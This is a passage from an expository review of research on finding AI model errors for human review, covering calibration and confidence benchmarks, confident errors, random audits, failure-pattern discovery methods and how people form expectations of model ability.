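Stated confidence varies a great deal between recent models. For *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions about physical situations, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did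 worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, scored 0.367. Brier scores also improve when a model is right more often, so these figures don't isolate how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Some models' stated confidence hardly varies. When Sánchez gave GPT-5.6 Sol only the documents it needed, it stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 answers, of which 83% were right. Fable 5's stated confidence varied more.

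A model's stated confidence may also reflect how famous a subject is more than what the model knows about it. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' confidence with the fame of a question's subject and with whether the model had answered that question correctly before. GPT-4o's and Gemini's confidence followed fame more closely than knowledge, while Claude's followed both about equally. A review queue based on confidence that follows fame would fill up with obscure subjects and miss mistakes about famous ones.

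In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models judge their chances of success better as they work through a task. They asked ten models for an estimate after every step of long programming tasks. Only four models' estimates distinguished successes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models, up to Sonnet 4.5, became more overconfident as they worked.

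In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their answers on several scales besides confidence, such as how much effort the task had taken. The best scale for each model predicted failures better than confidence did, by 7 to 10 points of AUC on average. This slightly overstates the method's advantage, since it compares confidence with whichever scale turned out best, but effort was often the best scale. Failures were easier to predict on tasks that needed recall than on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning.

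The models did not always act on their own ratings. On hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 28% of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could decline and first reflected on its confidence, effort and ability, it was right on 42% of the questions it answered. Gemini 3 Flash improved only from 52% to 53% because it seldom declined, even though its ratings were informative. A separate rule that uses the model's ratings is therefore a safer way to choose cases for review than the model's own decisions to decline.

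In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a model's past results to estimate how likely it is to be right. Their method finds 50 similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, and calculates how often it was right. It then shows the model some of this history, asks for a new estimate, and averages that estimate with the past success rate. On models including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, this matched or beat agreement among ten samples in 23 of 24 comparisons of AUC, while needing only one answer. On agentic tasks, setting aside the least confident 10% of cases raised the success rate on the rest by up to 8.7 points. For a model that succeeds 80% of the time, even a perfect error detector could add only 8.9 points by setting aside 10% of cases. The method requires someone to have graded the past tasks.

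### Confident errors

A confident error is a wrong answer that the model gives with high confidence. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) calls these errors by an older name, "unknown unknowns", and gives the example of a classifier that confidently labels dogs with light fur as cats. A review that starts with the least confident cases reaches these errors last, and with a limited budget it never reaches them. Adding reviewers won't help much unless they can get through nearly the whole list.

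Most of a model's errors can be confident ones even when few of its confident answers are wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on judging which of several answers was best. On one benchmark, GPT-4.1 made 1,200 judgements with a confidence of at least 0.9. Only 72 of them (6%) were wrong, but those 72 were 53% of all its errors. In the harder version of Sánchez's test, where the six models had to search the whole folder, they stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of their wrong answers, or about 50% under the more lenient grading.

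Even a well-calibrated model makes some confident errors. Of the answers to which it gives 90% confidence, about one in ten is wrong. Errors are more worrying when they are concentrated in groups of inputs where the model is wrong much more often than its confidence implies, and *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* proposes searching for such groups. Knowledge gaps are a likely source of them, because a model trained without examples of light-furred dogs may be no less confident when it classifies one.

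Finding such errors requires information other than the confidence score. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) uses simple rules about what outputs make sense. For example, a car in a video should not briefly disappear and then reappear. The rules found errors at the 94th percentile of the model's confidence, which people reviewing only low-confidence outputs would have missed.

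### Reviewing words instead of cases

Liu, Guo and Mahmud (2021), in *When and Why does a Model Fail?*, described an early system that combined a detector with human review and looked for the same kind of error in a different way. They worked with a classifier that labels short texts as positive, negative or neutral. They removed words from its training texts one at a time and measured how much its probabilities changed. This gave a list of the most influential words and the direction in which each pushed the classifier.

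Crowd workers then reviewed the top 2,000 words. For each word, they saw a dictionary definition and whether the classifier had learned it as positive or negative, then rated whether they agreed. Collecting about 10,000 judgements took an hour. The workers found 161 words that the classifier had learned wrongly, including "panera" (a restaurant chain) as positive and "netflix" as negative.

The detector uses these words to score new texts:

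**Error score** = total contribution of the wrongly learned words ÷ total contribution of all words that push towards the classifier's answer

The classifier labelled "Panera gives me diarrhea" positive. "Panera" contributed 0.576 to that answer and "gives" contributed 0.046. Dividing the contribution of "Panera" by the sum of the two, 0.622, gives a score of 0.93. The classifier also labelled "Panera is good" positive, but there "good" contributed about as much as "Panera", so the score is 0.50.

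The classifier got 82 of the 100 texts with the highest error scores wrong, compared with 71 of the 100 texts on which it was least confident. Among the top 400 texts, it got about 69% wrong under either method. These rates are less impressive because the classifier was right only 46.3% of the time, so 100 random texts would have contained about 54 errors. The more interesting result is that, with a strict threshold, the classifier had assigned a probability above 0.7 to about 40% of the errors found using the error scores. Reviewing the texts with the lowest confidence would have missed almost all of these.

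This method uses people's time very efficiently, because one judgement about a word applies to every text that contains it. But it covers only errors that come from single words, and the workers judged words without seeing the classifier's answers to whole texts. Liu and colleagues did not test whether anyone could predict the classifier's answers better afterwards, though a developer who read the list of 161 words might well be able to.

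### What random audits add

The simplest protection against errors a model makes with high confidence is to review a random sample of the accepted answers. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) does this, but samples fewer high-confidence cases than doubtful ones.

In the example with 1,000 cases, suppose the clinic uses 50 of its 200 reviews for audits. With an AUC of 0.75, the 150 most doubtful cases contain about 41 errors, and 50 random cases from the other 850 contain three or four more. The clinic would then catch about 45 errors a month, about five fewer than if all the reviews had gone to doubtful cases.

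In return, the clinic can estimate the error rate among the answers that nobody checks, which it otherwise couldn't know. One month's estimate is rough, because three errors in 50 audits fit a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%. After eight months and 400 audits, the margin is about 2.5 percentage points either way, provided the classifier hasn't changed.

Random audits are much worse at finding rare faults than at estimating accuracy. If one accepted answer in 100 has a certain fault, a random audit of 50 accepted answers will miss it about 60% of the time. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) likewise say in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* that random sampling lets people estimate accuracy, but that they have to search deliberately for high-confidence errors.

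### What a queue of doubtful cases does to the reviewer

The detector also determines which part of the model's behaviour the reviewer learns about. As with active learning, she may end up underestimating the model. The following argument is based on the worked example, not on experimental findings.

When the detector has an AUC of 0.75, the reviewer sees 200 cases, of which the classifier got 50 wrong. If she takes them as typical, she will conclude that the classifier is right 75% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. A better detector would lower her estimate further, to 62% with an AUC of 0.90 and 50% with a perfect detector. A colleague who sees only the accepted answers will overestimate the classifier's accuracy, so the two may disagree even if both remember their cases correctly.

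The selection can also hide what the errors have in common. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 photographs are blurred, 80 of the 100 errors are among them, and the detector sends exactly those 200 for review. The dermatologist correctly learns that the classifier gets 40% of blurred photographs wrong, but she sees no sharp ones, so she cannot tell whether it does equally badly on those. She also misses the 20 errors on sharp photographs.

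Audits help with both problems if the reviewer keeps audited cases separate from the queue. If the queue holds 20% of cases and has an error rate of 25%, and the rate estimated from audits of the rest is 6.25%, the estimated overall rate is 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 6.25% = 10%. Counting errors across the queue and the audited cases together would still overestimate the rate.

Reviewers who know how the queue selects cases may partly correct for it without doing this calculation. To find out, researchers could give one group the doubtful cases and another a random sample of the same size, then ask both groups to estimate the model's accuracy and predict its failures on new cases. The group given the doubtful cases might do worse on both tasks, even though it would have seen more errors.

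## Finding recurring faults and gaps in what a model knows

Suppose the dermatologist has worked through her queue and found 50 photographs that the model got wrong. She won't see those same photographs next month, so the list helps her only if she can work out what they have in common. A description such as "blurred photographs" is short enough to remember and pass on to a colleague, and it applies to photographs that nobody has seen yet.

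Describing a recurring fault from a list of errors is hard, partly because many errors are one-offs. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, note that in ordinary software a single bug report can lead an engineer to the faulty code. A model's wrong answer can't be traced in this way, so developers need several examples of a problem before they can recognise it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, mention an earlier experiment of their own in which participants had to describe where a simulated AI did much worse or much better than people. Only half of them described these areas accurately, and those who did then performed significantly better than the rest.

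### Error coverage and error ratio

A failure pattern describes in words a kind of input that the model often gets wrong. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures of whether a pattern is worth teaching. Let G be the cases that fit the pattern, W all the cases the model gets wrong, and C all the cases it gets right.

- **Error coverage** = |G ∩ W| / |W|, the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern
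- **Error ratio** = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|, the wrong answers divided by the right answers among the cases that fit

For the invented clinic's 1,000 photographs and 100 errors, somebody might propose these three patterns:

| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Error coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photographs | 80 | 120 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Blurred photographs of the scalp | 9 | 1 | 9% | 9 |
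| Photographs taken with a phone (all of them) | 100 | 900 | 100% | 0.11 |

An error ratio of r means that the model is wrong on r / (1 + r) of the cases that fit a pattern, so the classifier gets 40% of blurred photographs wrong. The phone pattern covers every error but is useless, because its error ratio is the same as the classifier's overall error ratio. The scalp pattern is a very reliable warning, but someone who knows only that pattern will fail to anticipate 91 of the 100 errors.

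Combining coverage and error ratio into one number is risky. Mapper Graphs, a discovery method that Stringham and colleagues tested, ranks groups of cases by multiplying the two. Blurred photographs score 0.53 and blurred scalps score 0.81, so the scalp pattern would rank first, although most patients would gain more from the general rule about blur.

The right cutoff for the error ratio depends on the stakes. Stringham and colleagues used 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least one time in three, but they note that one time in four might already matter in medical diagnosis. They then checked whether real models have patterns that reach the cutoff, using the categories that came with two question sets. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions sorted by subject, and MathCAMPS has 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by 49 curriculum standards.

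Every mathematics subject in MMLU passed the cutoff as a failure pattern for GPT-3.5-turbo. Together these patterns cover all of its errors on that part of the test, but they amount only to "don't use it for mathematics". On MathCAMPS, five standards passed the cutoff for GPT-3.5-turbo and covered 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a much better model, only one standard passed, and it covered 11.2%, so a person who had learned that pattern would still have no warning of almost nine in ten of the model's errors. There may be finer patterns that cut across the curriculum. A lower cutoff would admit more patterns, but it would also warn people off questions that the model usually gets right.

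The researchers also excluded one standard as an outlier because accuracy on it was 0%. With no right answers to divide by, the error ratio has no finite value. Users would presumably most like to know about patterns like this, though.

### Searching for regions with many errors

Photographs of moles don't come sorted by curriculum standard, so somebody or something has to propose the patterns. Automatic methods for this go by the name of slice discovery, a slice being a subset of cases with something in common. Most of them work roughly like this:

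1. A program converts every case into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar cases.
2. It searches for regions, groups of cases with similar embeddings, in which the model is often wrong.
3. A language model reads examples from each region and describes what they share.

The result depends heavily on the embedding. If the embedding mostly reflects what a photograph shows and barely reflects its sharpness, blurred photographs will be scattered across many regions and the program won't find them.

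IntegrAI, the method of Mozannar and colleagues, adds something to this recipe. It searches for regions where people's existing habit of relying on the AI, or of ignoring it, leads to worse decisions than the opposite would. For this it needs the right answer to each case, the answer people give on their own, and a record of whether they relied on the AI when they had the choice. The gain from a region N is

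G(N, R̂, R₀) = Σ [ l(yᵢ, H_R₀(xᵢ, aᵢ)) − l(yᵢ, H_R̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ], summed over the cases i in N.

Here xᵢ is the case, aᵢ is the AI's advice and yᵢ is the right answer. R₀ is the person's existing habit, R̂ is the new rule ("use the AI here" or "ignore it here"), and H is the decision of a person who follows the habit or rule in its subscript. If the loss l is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the gain is the number of errors the new rule prevents minus the number it causes.

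Suppose a region contains 50 blurred photographs. The classifier gets 20 of them wrong, and the clinic's nurses, judging for themselves, get 8 wrong. If the nurses usually accept the classifier's answers, a rule to ignore it on these photographs gains 20 − 8 = 12 correct answers. If they already ignore it there, the rule gains nothing, even though the classifier makes just as many errors. Now suppose another region contains 50 photographs of moles on feet. The classifier gets 2 wrong, and the nurses, who distrust it on feet, get 10 wrong. A rule to use the classifier gains 10 − 2 = 8 correct answers. The classifier has no particular fault on feet, but the nurses' mental model of it needs correcting.

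The algorithm adds regions one at a time. Each region has a centre and a radius in the embedding space, plus weights that make some dimensions count more than others. The algorithm adjusts all of these to increase the gain. It also penalises regions that are too small or too large to teach, and regions where the same advice would not suit most cases.

The program then has to put each region into words. Simply asking a language model to summarise it can produce a description that fits plenty of cases outside it too, so IntegrAI uses a loop of counterexamples:

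1. The language model gets text captions of 15 random cases from inside the region and 5 from outside, and describes what sets the inside apart.
2. The program finds the outside case that best matches the description, and the inside case that matches it least.
3. It adds both to the examples, and the language model writes a new description.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds.

Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with a region of road pictures that show highways at night without cars. The first description covered night-time highways in all sorts of weather but omitted the lack of traffic, because captions usually mention cars only when there are some. The search for counterexamples then found a city street at night with lots of cars. After another round, the description included "clear and uncongested highway". Many knowledge gaps probably have this problem, since the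 important feature of a case may be the absence of something.

The loop is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. In one test, the program had to name the object that a set of pictures had in common. It called a set of apples "fruit" when it had no examples from outside the set, and "apple" when it did. Across all the objects, though, the average similarity between its answers and the right names was 65.1 without outside examples, 67.0 with them and 68.0 after ten rounds of counterexamples, with a standard error of about 3 on each figure. Picking the most representative existing caption scored 39.8, so most of the improvement came from having a language model write the summary.

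A bigger worry is that the regions IntegrAI finds may be wrong. Mozannar and colleagues simulated an AI and a person with known strengths and weaknesses, such as an AI that is good at daytime scenes and bad at highways, and tested how well IntegrAI recovered those regions. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random grouping and 1 for a perfect match. IntegrAI scored 0.02 on road scenes, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.17 on exam questions. It beat three older methods, which scored between 0.01 and 0.11, on two of the three sets, but no method came close to recovering the true regions.

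Regions can be somewhat useful even if they don't match the true ones. On road scenes, a simulated person who followed the advice for ten of IntegrAI's regions would have been wrong 17.8% of the time, compared with about 19% for the older methods' regions. On the other three datasets, IntegrAI matched the best older method or came within 0.2 points of it. But these offline tests used coin tosses in place of people's real habits of reliance, so they hardly tested the idea that distinguishes IntegrAI from the older methods.

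### Patterns that people help to describe

People notice things about a picture that an embedding may not capture. In *Towards Accountable AI*, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) combined people's observations with automatic grouping in a method called Pandora. They tried it on a 2015 system that captioned pictures. Its detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model turned the words into candidate captions, and a third component chose among them. Crowd workers corrected the detector's word lists for 1,000 pictures and judged the final captions, finding 57.8% satisfactory.

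Pandora groups the pictures by the objects in them. For each group it fits a decision tree, a short series of questions about the picture that ends in a prediction of whether the caption will satisfy people. These trees were right 75.6% of the time on average, compared with 59.7% for a single tree fitted to all the pictures. Some of that accuracy comes from knowing a picture's group. In the ten groups for which Nushi and colleagues give figures, always predicting the group's more common outcome would have been right about 71% of the time on average, compared with about 81% for the trees.

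The results depended on whether the groups came from people's word lists or the detector's. Captions were satisfactory for 80% of the pictures that people's lists put in the baseball group, but for only 63% of those that the detector's lists put there, apparently because the detector often reported baseball where there wasn't any. It also reported a cat in 20% of the pictures, though only 3.8% contained one. An engineer who can see the detector's output can use a reported cat as a warning sign, but a user who sees only the picture and the caption needs patterns based on what the picture shows, and finding those took human labelling.

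Cabrera and colleagues let people write the explanations. They trained a model to tell whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses, showed crowd workers some of its errors, and asked them for a sentence on why it might have failed. They collected 163 of these failure reports, though the model was more than 99% accurate overall. A program called Deblinder maps the reports' key phrases, placing similar ones close together. A developer who sees "thin", "transparent" and "rims" near "glasses" may suspect that the model misses glasses with thin or clear frames.

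Ten people with at least three years' experience of machine learning tried the program. Seven of them came to suspect thin, clear or missing rims, five suspected dark or tinted lenses, and four suspected covered eyes. All ten had read the same reports, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

Failure reports can't show how often a model is wrong because they cover only errors. One of the ten participants did not realise at first that all the reports were about wrong answers. The reasons given in the reports can also be mistaken. For example, someone might blame clear glasses frames for errors when the real cause is that the people wearing them happened to wear them low on the nose. Deblinder therefore lets developers test a suspected cause. They can search for new photographs that fit it and see how often the model is right, or edit a photograph, for instance by darkening the frames,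 and see whether the answer changes.

Cabrera and colleagues also retrained the model with 673 extra photographs, chosen to include many clear glasses and covered faces. At almost every training set size, this model did better than one retrained with 644 extra photographs of people in general, with and without glasses, although the extra photographs made less difference as the training set grew. This is good evidence that the suspicions were useful for repairing the model, but not that each one was right.

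Designers who want to build an app on somebody else's model often start without a list of its errors. *fAIlureNotes* (Moore, Liao and Subramonyam, 2023) describes a program that helps them find these errors. The designer picks a picture that a future user might take and marks the objects the user would expect the model to find. The program runs the model and sorts the mismatches into missing, wrong and unnecessary detections. It also checks whether the model can give each expected label.

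That last check proved important when ten practitioners used the program to plan a language-learning app that names the objects in a photograph. The model had no label for two thirds of the objects they marked. One of them had earlier tried the same model on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, and had wondered whether reflections were causing its trouble with a cooking pot. He thought that fAIlureNotes would have shown him straight away that the pot was outside the range of objects the model could label. He could have collected pictures of less shiny pots for a long time without finding this knowledge gap.

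Participants wrote down an average of 1.6 groups of failures each with fAIlureNotes and none with the Hugging Face page, though five described patterns aloud while using the page. The comparison is a little unfair because fAIlureNotes has a canvas for sorting and annotating failures and the page doesn't. Participants could test only a few pictures, since each took about six minutes, and Moore and colleagues did not check whether the same groups of failures appeared with new pictures.

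### Paying people to find confident errors

Some faults are so rare that hardly any sample will contain them. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes this problem for a classifier that looks for hate speech on web pages. It estimates that fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the classifier catches 95% of those pages, a person checking pages at random would have to check about 20,000 to find one that it missed.

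They paid crowd workers to look for these pages instead. Workers got a token payment for submitting web addresses and a bonus of up to 50 cents for each error they found. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. The first designs worked badly. Workers had to wait up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers began showing them the classifier's answer immediately, workers mostly sent in harmless pages that it had flagged, which are much easier to find than missed hate speech. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then split the work into two tasks, one for each type of error, so that they could reject irrelevant pages quickly.

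In the final version, the hate speech classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages that paid workers submitted, and a second classifier, for adult content, was wrong on more than 25%. When people checked random samples spread evenly over the classifiers' confidence levels, they found errors in 9% and 16% of pages respectively. A quarter of the errors that the paid workers found were pages that the classifier had labelled harmless with 100% confidence. The percentages leave out pages that workers looked at and decided not to submit, so they overstate the paid search's efficiency if the workers' time counts as well as the checkers'.

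Attenberg and colleagues also fitted a new model to the workers' finds and concluded that the errors formed coherent groups that the classifier had missed. As Cabrera and colleagues point out, Attenberg's team did not describe those groups. A paid search can't establish coverage or an error ratio, because the workers choose which pages to submit. Its finds are better treated as leads to follow up with a sample of similar pages. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* guides the search by showing workers a simple rule that approximates how the model makes its confident predictions and challenging them to contradict it.

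### Comparing what a model should know with what it uses

A search for a model's errors can miss a gap in its knowledge that has not caused any yet. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and their colleagues have tried to find such gaps by asking people what a model should have learned and comparing their answers with what it appears to use.

*What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) looks for recurring faults and knowledge gaps in models that recognise indoor scenes. One group of crowd workers sees a photograph of a kitchen and picks out the fewest objects needed to identify it, such as the oven and the counter. Another group sees the same photograph with a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the model, and names the objects in the highlighted areas. Suppose the model answered "conference room" and the highlighted objects are a chair and the ceiling.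 Comparing the two groups' lists then gives two possible descriptions of the error, that the model missed the oven or that it relied on the chair. A program then finds similar photographs that the model also labelled with high confidence, and flags them as likely errors of the same kind.

Usually nobody knows the true reason for a model's error, so there is nothing to score such descriptions against. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues got around this by planting nine faults, of two types, in two image networks, ResNet and DenseNet. For example, they kept ovens out of the kitchen photographs in the training set, so that the models could not learn to connect ovens with kitchens. For the other type, they removed photographs with beds from every category except bedrooms, for example, which encourages a model to label any room with a bed "bedroom".

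After workers annotated 300 photographs from the main test set, the method found 61% of the 1,115 confident errors that ResNet made by relying on the wrong object, and 91% of the method's flags for these errors were correct. It also found 60% of the 428 errors that came from missing an object, but only 52% of those flags were correct. The results varied widely between faults. On a second test set, the method found 5% of the errors due to one planted fault (the training photographs of conference rooms had no woman at a table) and none of the 13 due to another.

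People's annotations improved precision (the share of flags that were correct) by 26% and recall (the share of errors found) by 10%, compared with a version without any human input. The list of what the model should know accounted for only about 5% of each, and naming what the heat maps highlighted accounted for most of the improvement. However, the planted faults tested the whole pipeline, and no person had to study the model and say what was wrong with it, so the scores are little evidence of what a reviewer would have understood.

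*XCrowd* (Smirnova, Yang and Cudre-Mauroux, 2024) applied the same idea to text. Its models classify how two entities named in a sentence are related, for instance as siblings. Workers highlighted the words that justify the answer, and a program estimated which words had influenced the model. When SpanBERT, one of the language models tested, was right, workers had also highlighted 78% of the words it appeared to rely on, compared with 44% when it was wrong. Some of this difference is expected, because workers highlighted words that support the true relation, while the program looked for words that support the model's answer.

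SpanBERT sometimes reached the right answer by relying on the wrong words, such as the date and place that often appear in a sentence giving a cause of death. Similarly, the 2017 model often answered "yellow" to questions about bananas, whatever the picture showed.

These comparisons were difficult to turn into warnings about new sentences. Smirnova and colleagues report that matching the model's apparent reasons against people's highlights catches up to 98% of errors, but only by flagging nearly every answer. For an older model, PA-LSTM, the method caught 83% of errors, and the published scores imply that it flagged about 92% of all answers to do so. Only 27% of the flagged answers were wrong, slightly fewer than the 30% expected from flagging at random. A decision tree that used the apparent reasons along with other features was more useful, catching 45% of errors with 49% of its flags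 correct. Without the reasons, it caught 36% of errors, and 45% of its flags were correct.

### How well programs recover known patterns

Stringham and colleagues had an easier way of getting known answers than planting faults. They first found which school standards and exam subjects passed their cutoff, then tested whether four automatic methods could rediscover them without seeing the labels.

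- **Plain prompting** gives GPT-4o all the questions that the model got wrong and asks what they have in common.
- **D5** gives it both the wrong and the right cases and asks what distinguishes them.
- **IntegrAI** works as above, but with a setting that makes it look only for the model's failures, without regard to people's habits.
- **Mapper Graphs** links overlapping clusters of embeddings into a network, merges neighbouring clusters that contain errors, and has GPT-4o describe the results.

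Another language model, o3-mini, rated how closely each generated description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), and its ratings agreed well with a human judge's. A method's score is the rating of its best-matching description for each known pattern, averaged over the patterns. Stringham and colleagues read some of the descriptions and judged that those rated 4 are generally detailed enough to teach, while those rated 3 often leave out something important.

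| Model and questions (number of known patterns) | Plain prompting | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school mathematics (1) | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, school mathematics (5) | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, school mathematics (7) | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, school mathematics (4) | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, school mathematics (7) | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
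| GPT-3.5-turbo, exam mathematics (5) | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, exam health subjects (2) | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Plain prompting came first or tied for first in five of the seven rows. IntegrAI never scored above 3.25, even when the model's written reasoning was also supplied, which helped in some cases and hurt in others. The researchers suggest vague descriptions may be one reason lessons based on IntegrAI did not improve people's answers to exam questions.

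The highest scores, on exam mathematics, are probably the least informative. Every subject in that set was a failure pattern, so a method could score well just by listing the subjects in the data. In the health set, only some subjects were failure patterns, and scores fell to 3.50 for plain prompting and 1.67 for Mapper Graphs.

The scoring also ignores false alarms. A method can propose ten patterns, and if one matches, the other nine don't count against it, even if they would lead people to avoid the model where it is reliable. This matters most for plain prompting, which leaves out the questions the model got right. If half of all the questions are about fractions, half of the errors may be too, and "fractions" will look like a pattern although the model is no worse at them than at anything else. Anyone who wants to teach such a description should first calculate its error ratio on a fresh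 sample.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to current models. GPT-4o, from 2024, is the newest model whose faults any of these experiments tried to describe. There was only one known pattern for the methods to find in GPT-4o, and the highest score for finding it was 3.67, from plain prompting with GPT-4o's written reasoning included.

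## What people learn from watching a model succeed and fail

Most people who use a model never get a list of its failure patterns. They see one answer after another and form their own idea of where it goes wrong. Suppose the dermatologist in the invented clinic sees the classifier mislabel a blurred photograph of a mole on the scalp. She could blame the blur, the hair or bad luck, and each explanation would lead her to expect something different from the next photograph. If the classifier then mislabels a blurred photograph of an arm and correctly labels a sharp photograph of a scalp, blur looks like the cause, and she can expect errors on blurred photographs of feet even though she hasn't seen any yet.

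This works only if the errors depend on something she can see and would think of. If the classifier fails because of how one brand of phone compresses its pictures, its mistakes will look random to her however many she reviews.

### Errors that follow a simple rule

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use "error boundary" to mean the line between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong. To test how its shape affects learning, they paid crowd workers to play a game in which objects of different shapes, sizes and colours passed along an assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to mark each object as defective. Players who accepted the recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a button that worked out the correct answer, but this earned them nothing. The rule for which objects were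 defective was random, so players had no relevant expertise and could make money only by learning when to rely on Marvin's recommendations.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player lost money on a small red circle and stopped accepting Marvin's advice on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue circles and learned to reject the advice on those too. After one more mistake on a small red circle, she apparently worked out that colour didn't matter, and she played perfectly from then on.

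Her first rule was too narrow, but a player can also settle on one that is too broad, such as distrusting all small objects. Players have less reason to correct that mistake, because they forgo only 4 cents with each unnecessary check.

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game. Players scored higher when one description covered all of Marvin's errors (such as red squares) than when it took two (red squares and small circles). They scored lower when the objects had more features, presumably because they had more possible explanations to rule out.

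Randomness in Marvin's errors hurt players' choices more, depending on where it occurred. Players' choices still improved with practice when Marvin was wrong on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fit the description and always right on objects that did not fit. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fit and 15% of the others, the share of players who made the best choice stayed close to 50%.

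Some of those players may have known the pattern but played cautiously. With a 15% error rate, accepting Marvin's advice on the "safe" objects earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, so they had little reason to take the risk. However, the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers in every version as likely spam. That probably also removed some people who tried to learn the pattern and failed, which would make learning look easier than it was.

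Real models tend to resemble the version with errors on both sides. The clinic's classifier gets 40% of blurred photographs wrong and 2.5% of sharp ones. So the dermatologist will see many blurred photographs labelled correctly and an occasional sharp one labelled wrongly, and both will seem to contradict the rule she is starting to form.

### What people infer from a single answer

Marvin's players had no reason to expect it to fail on one shape rather than another. People who use language models start with many expectations, mostly drawn from experience with other people. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how these expectations change. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise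 their estimate. The researchers use the term "human generalization function" for how people revise their estimate based on the answer they saw.

They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law exams to puzzles chosen because language models did badly on them. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, people usually left their estimate unchanged. That is often sensible, because a right answer about a television sitcom is little evidence that a model can do arithmetic. To collect fewer unchanged estimates, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and showed participants more of those pairs.

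BERT learned to predict people's reactions fairly well. On 492 new pairs it reached an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a baseline that used only whether the first answer was right, so people generalise in regular ways. The researchers then had BERT predict the reaction to 10,000 random pairs. Its average predicted probability that a person would change their estimate was 0.46 if the first answer was wrong and 0.32 if it was right. These figures are predictions, but the survey responses had the same tendency.

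For example, BERT predicted that people who see a model correctly answer a basic question about colour will hardly change their expectations about a hard chemistry question, but that they are more likely to change them if the model gets the colour question wrong. This reasoning works well for a chemistry student but can fail for a language model. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out a quantity in an economics problem and then failed at simple arithmetic. It also kept track of which players had swapped positions in a football match, but failed when the starting positions were slightly different. In both cases, people who saw the right answer had become more confident that the model would answer the other question correctly.

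Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested one likely reason, that people assume whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT was right on 82% of the problems, and did about equally well on the easy and the hard ones. But 911 other people estimated its chances at about 90% on the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was too low.

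The same assumption affected what they learned from seeing one result. Their estimates rose more after ChatGPT solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one, and fell more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. Neither difference was justified for this model.

People made a similar mistake when predicting a newer model's choices rather than whether its answers would be correct. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user in a series of decision problems. Their average predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

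### When a stronger model does worse in use

Vafa and colleagues give an example of how this can make a better model less useful. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Someone who tries both may correctly conclude that the first is only good for arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics.

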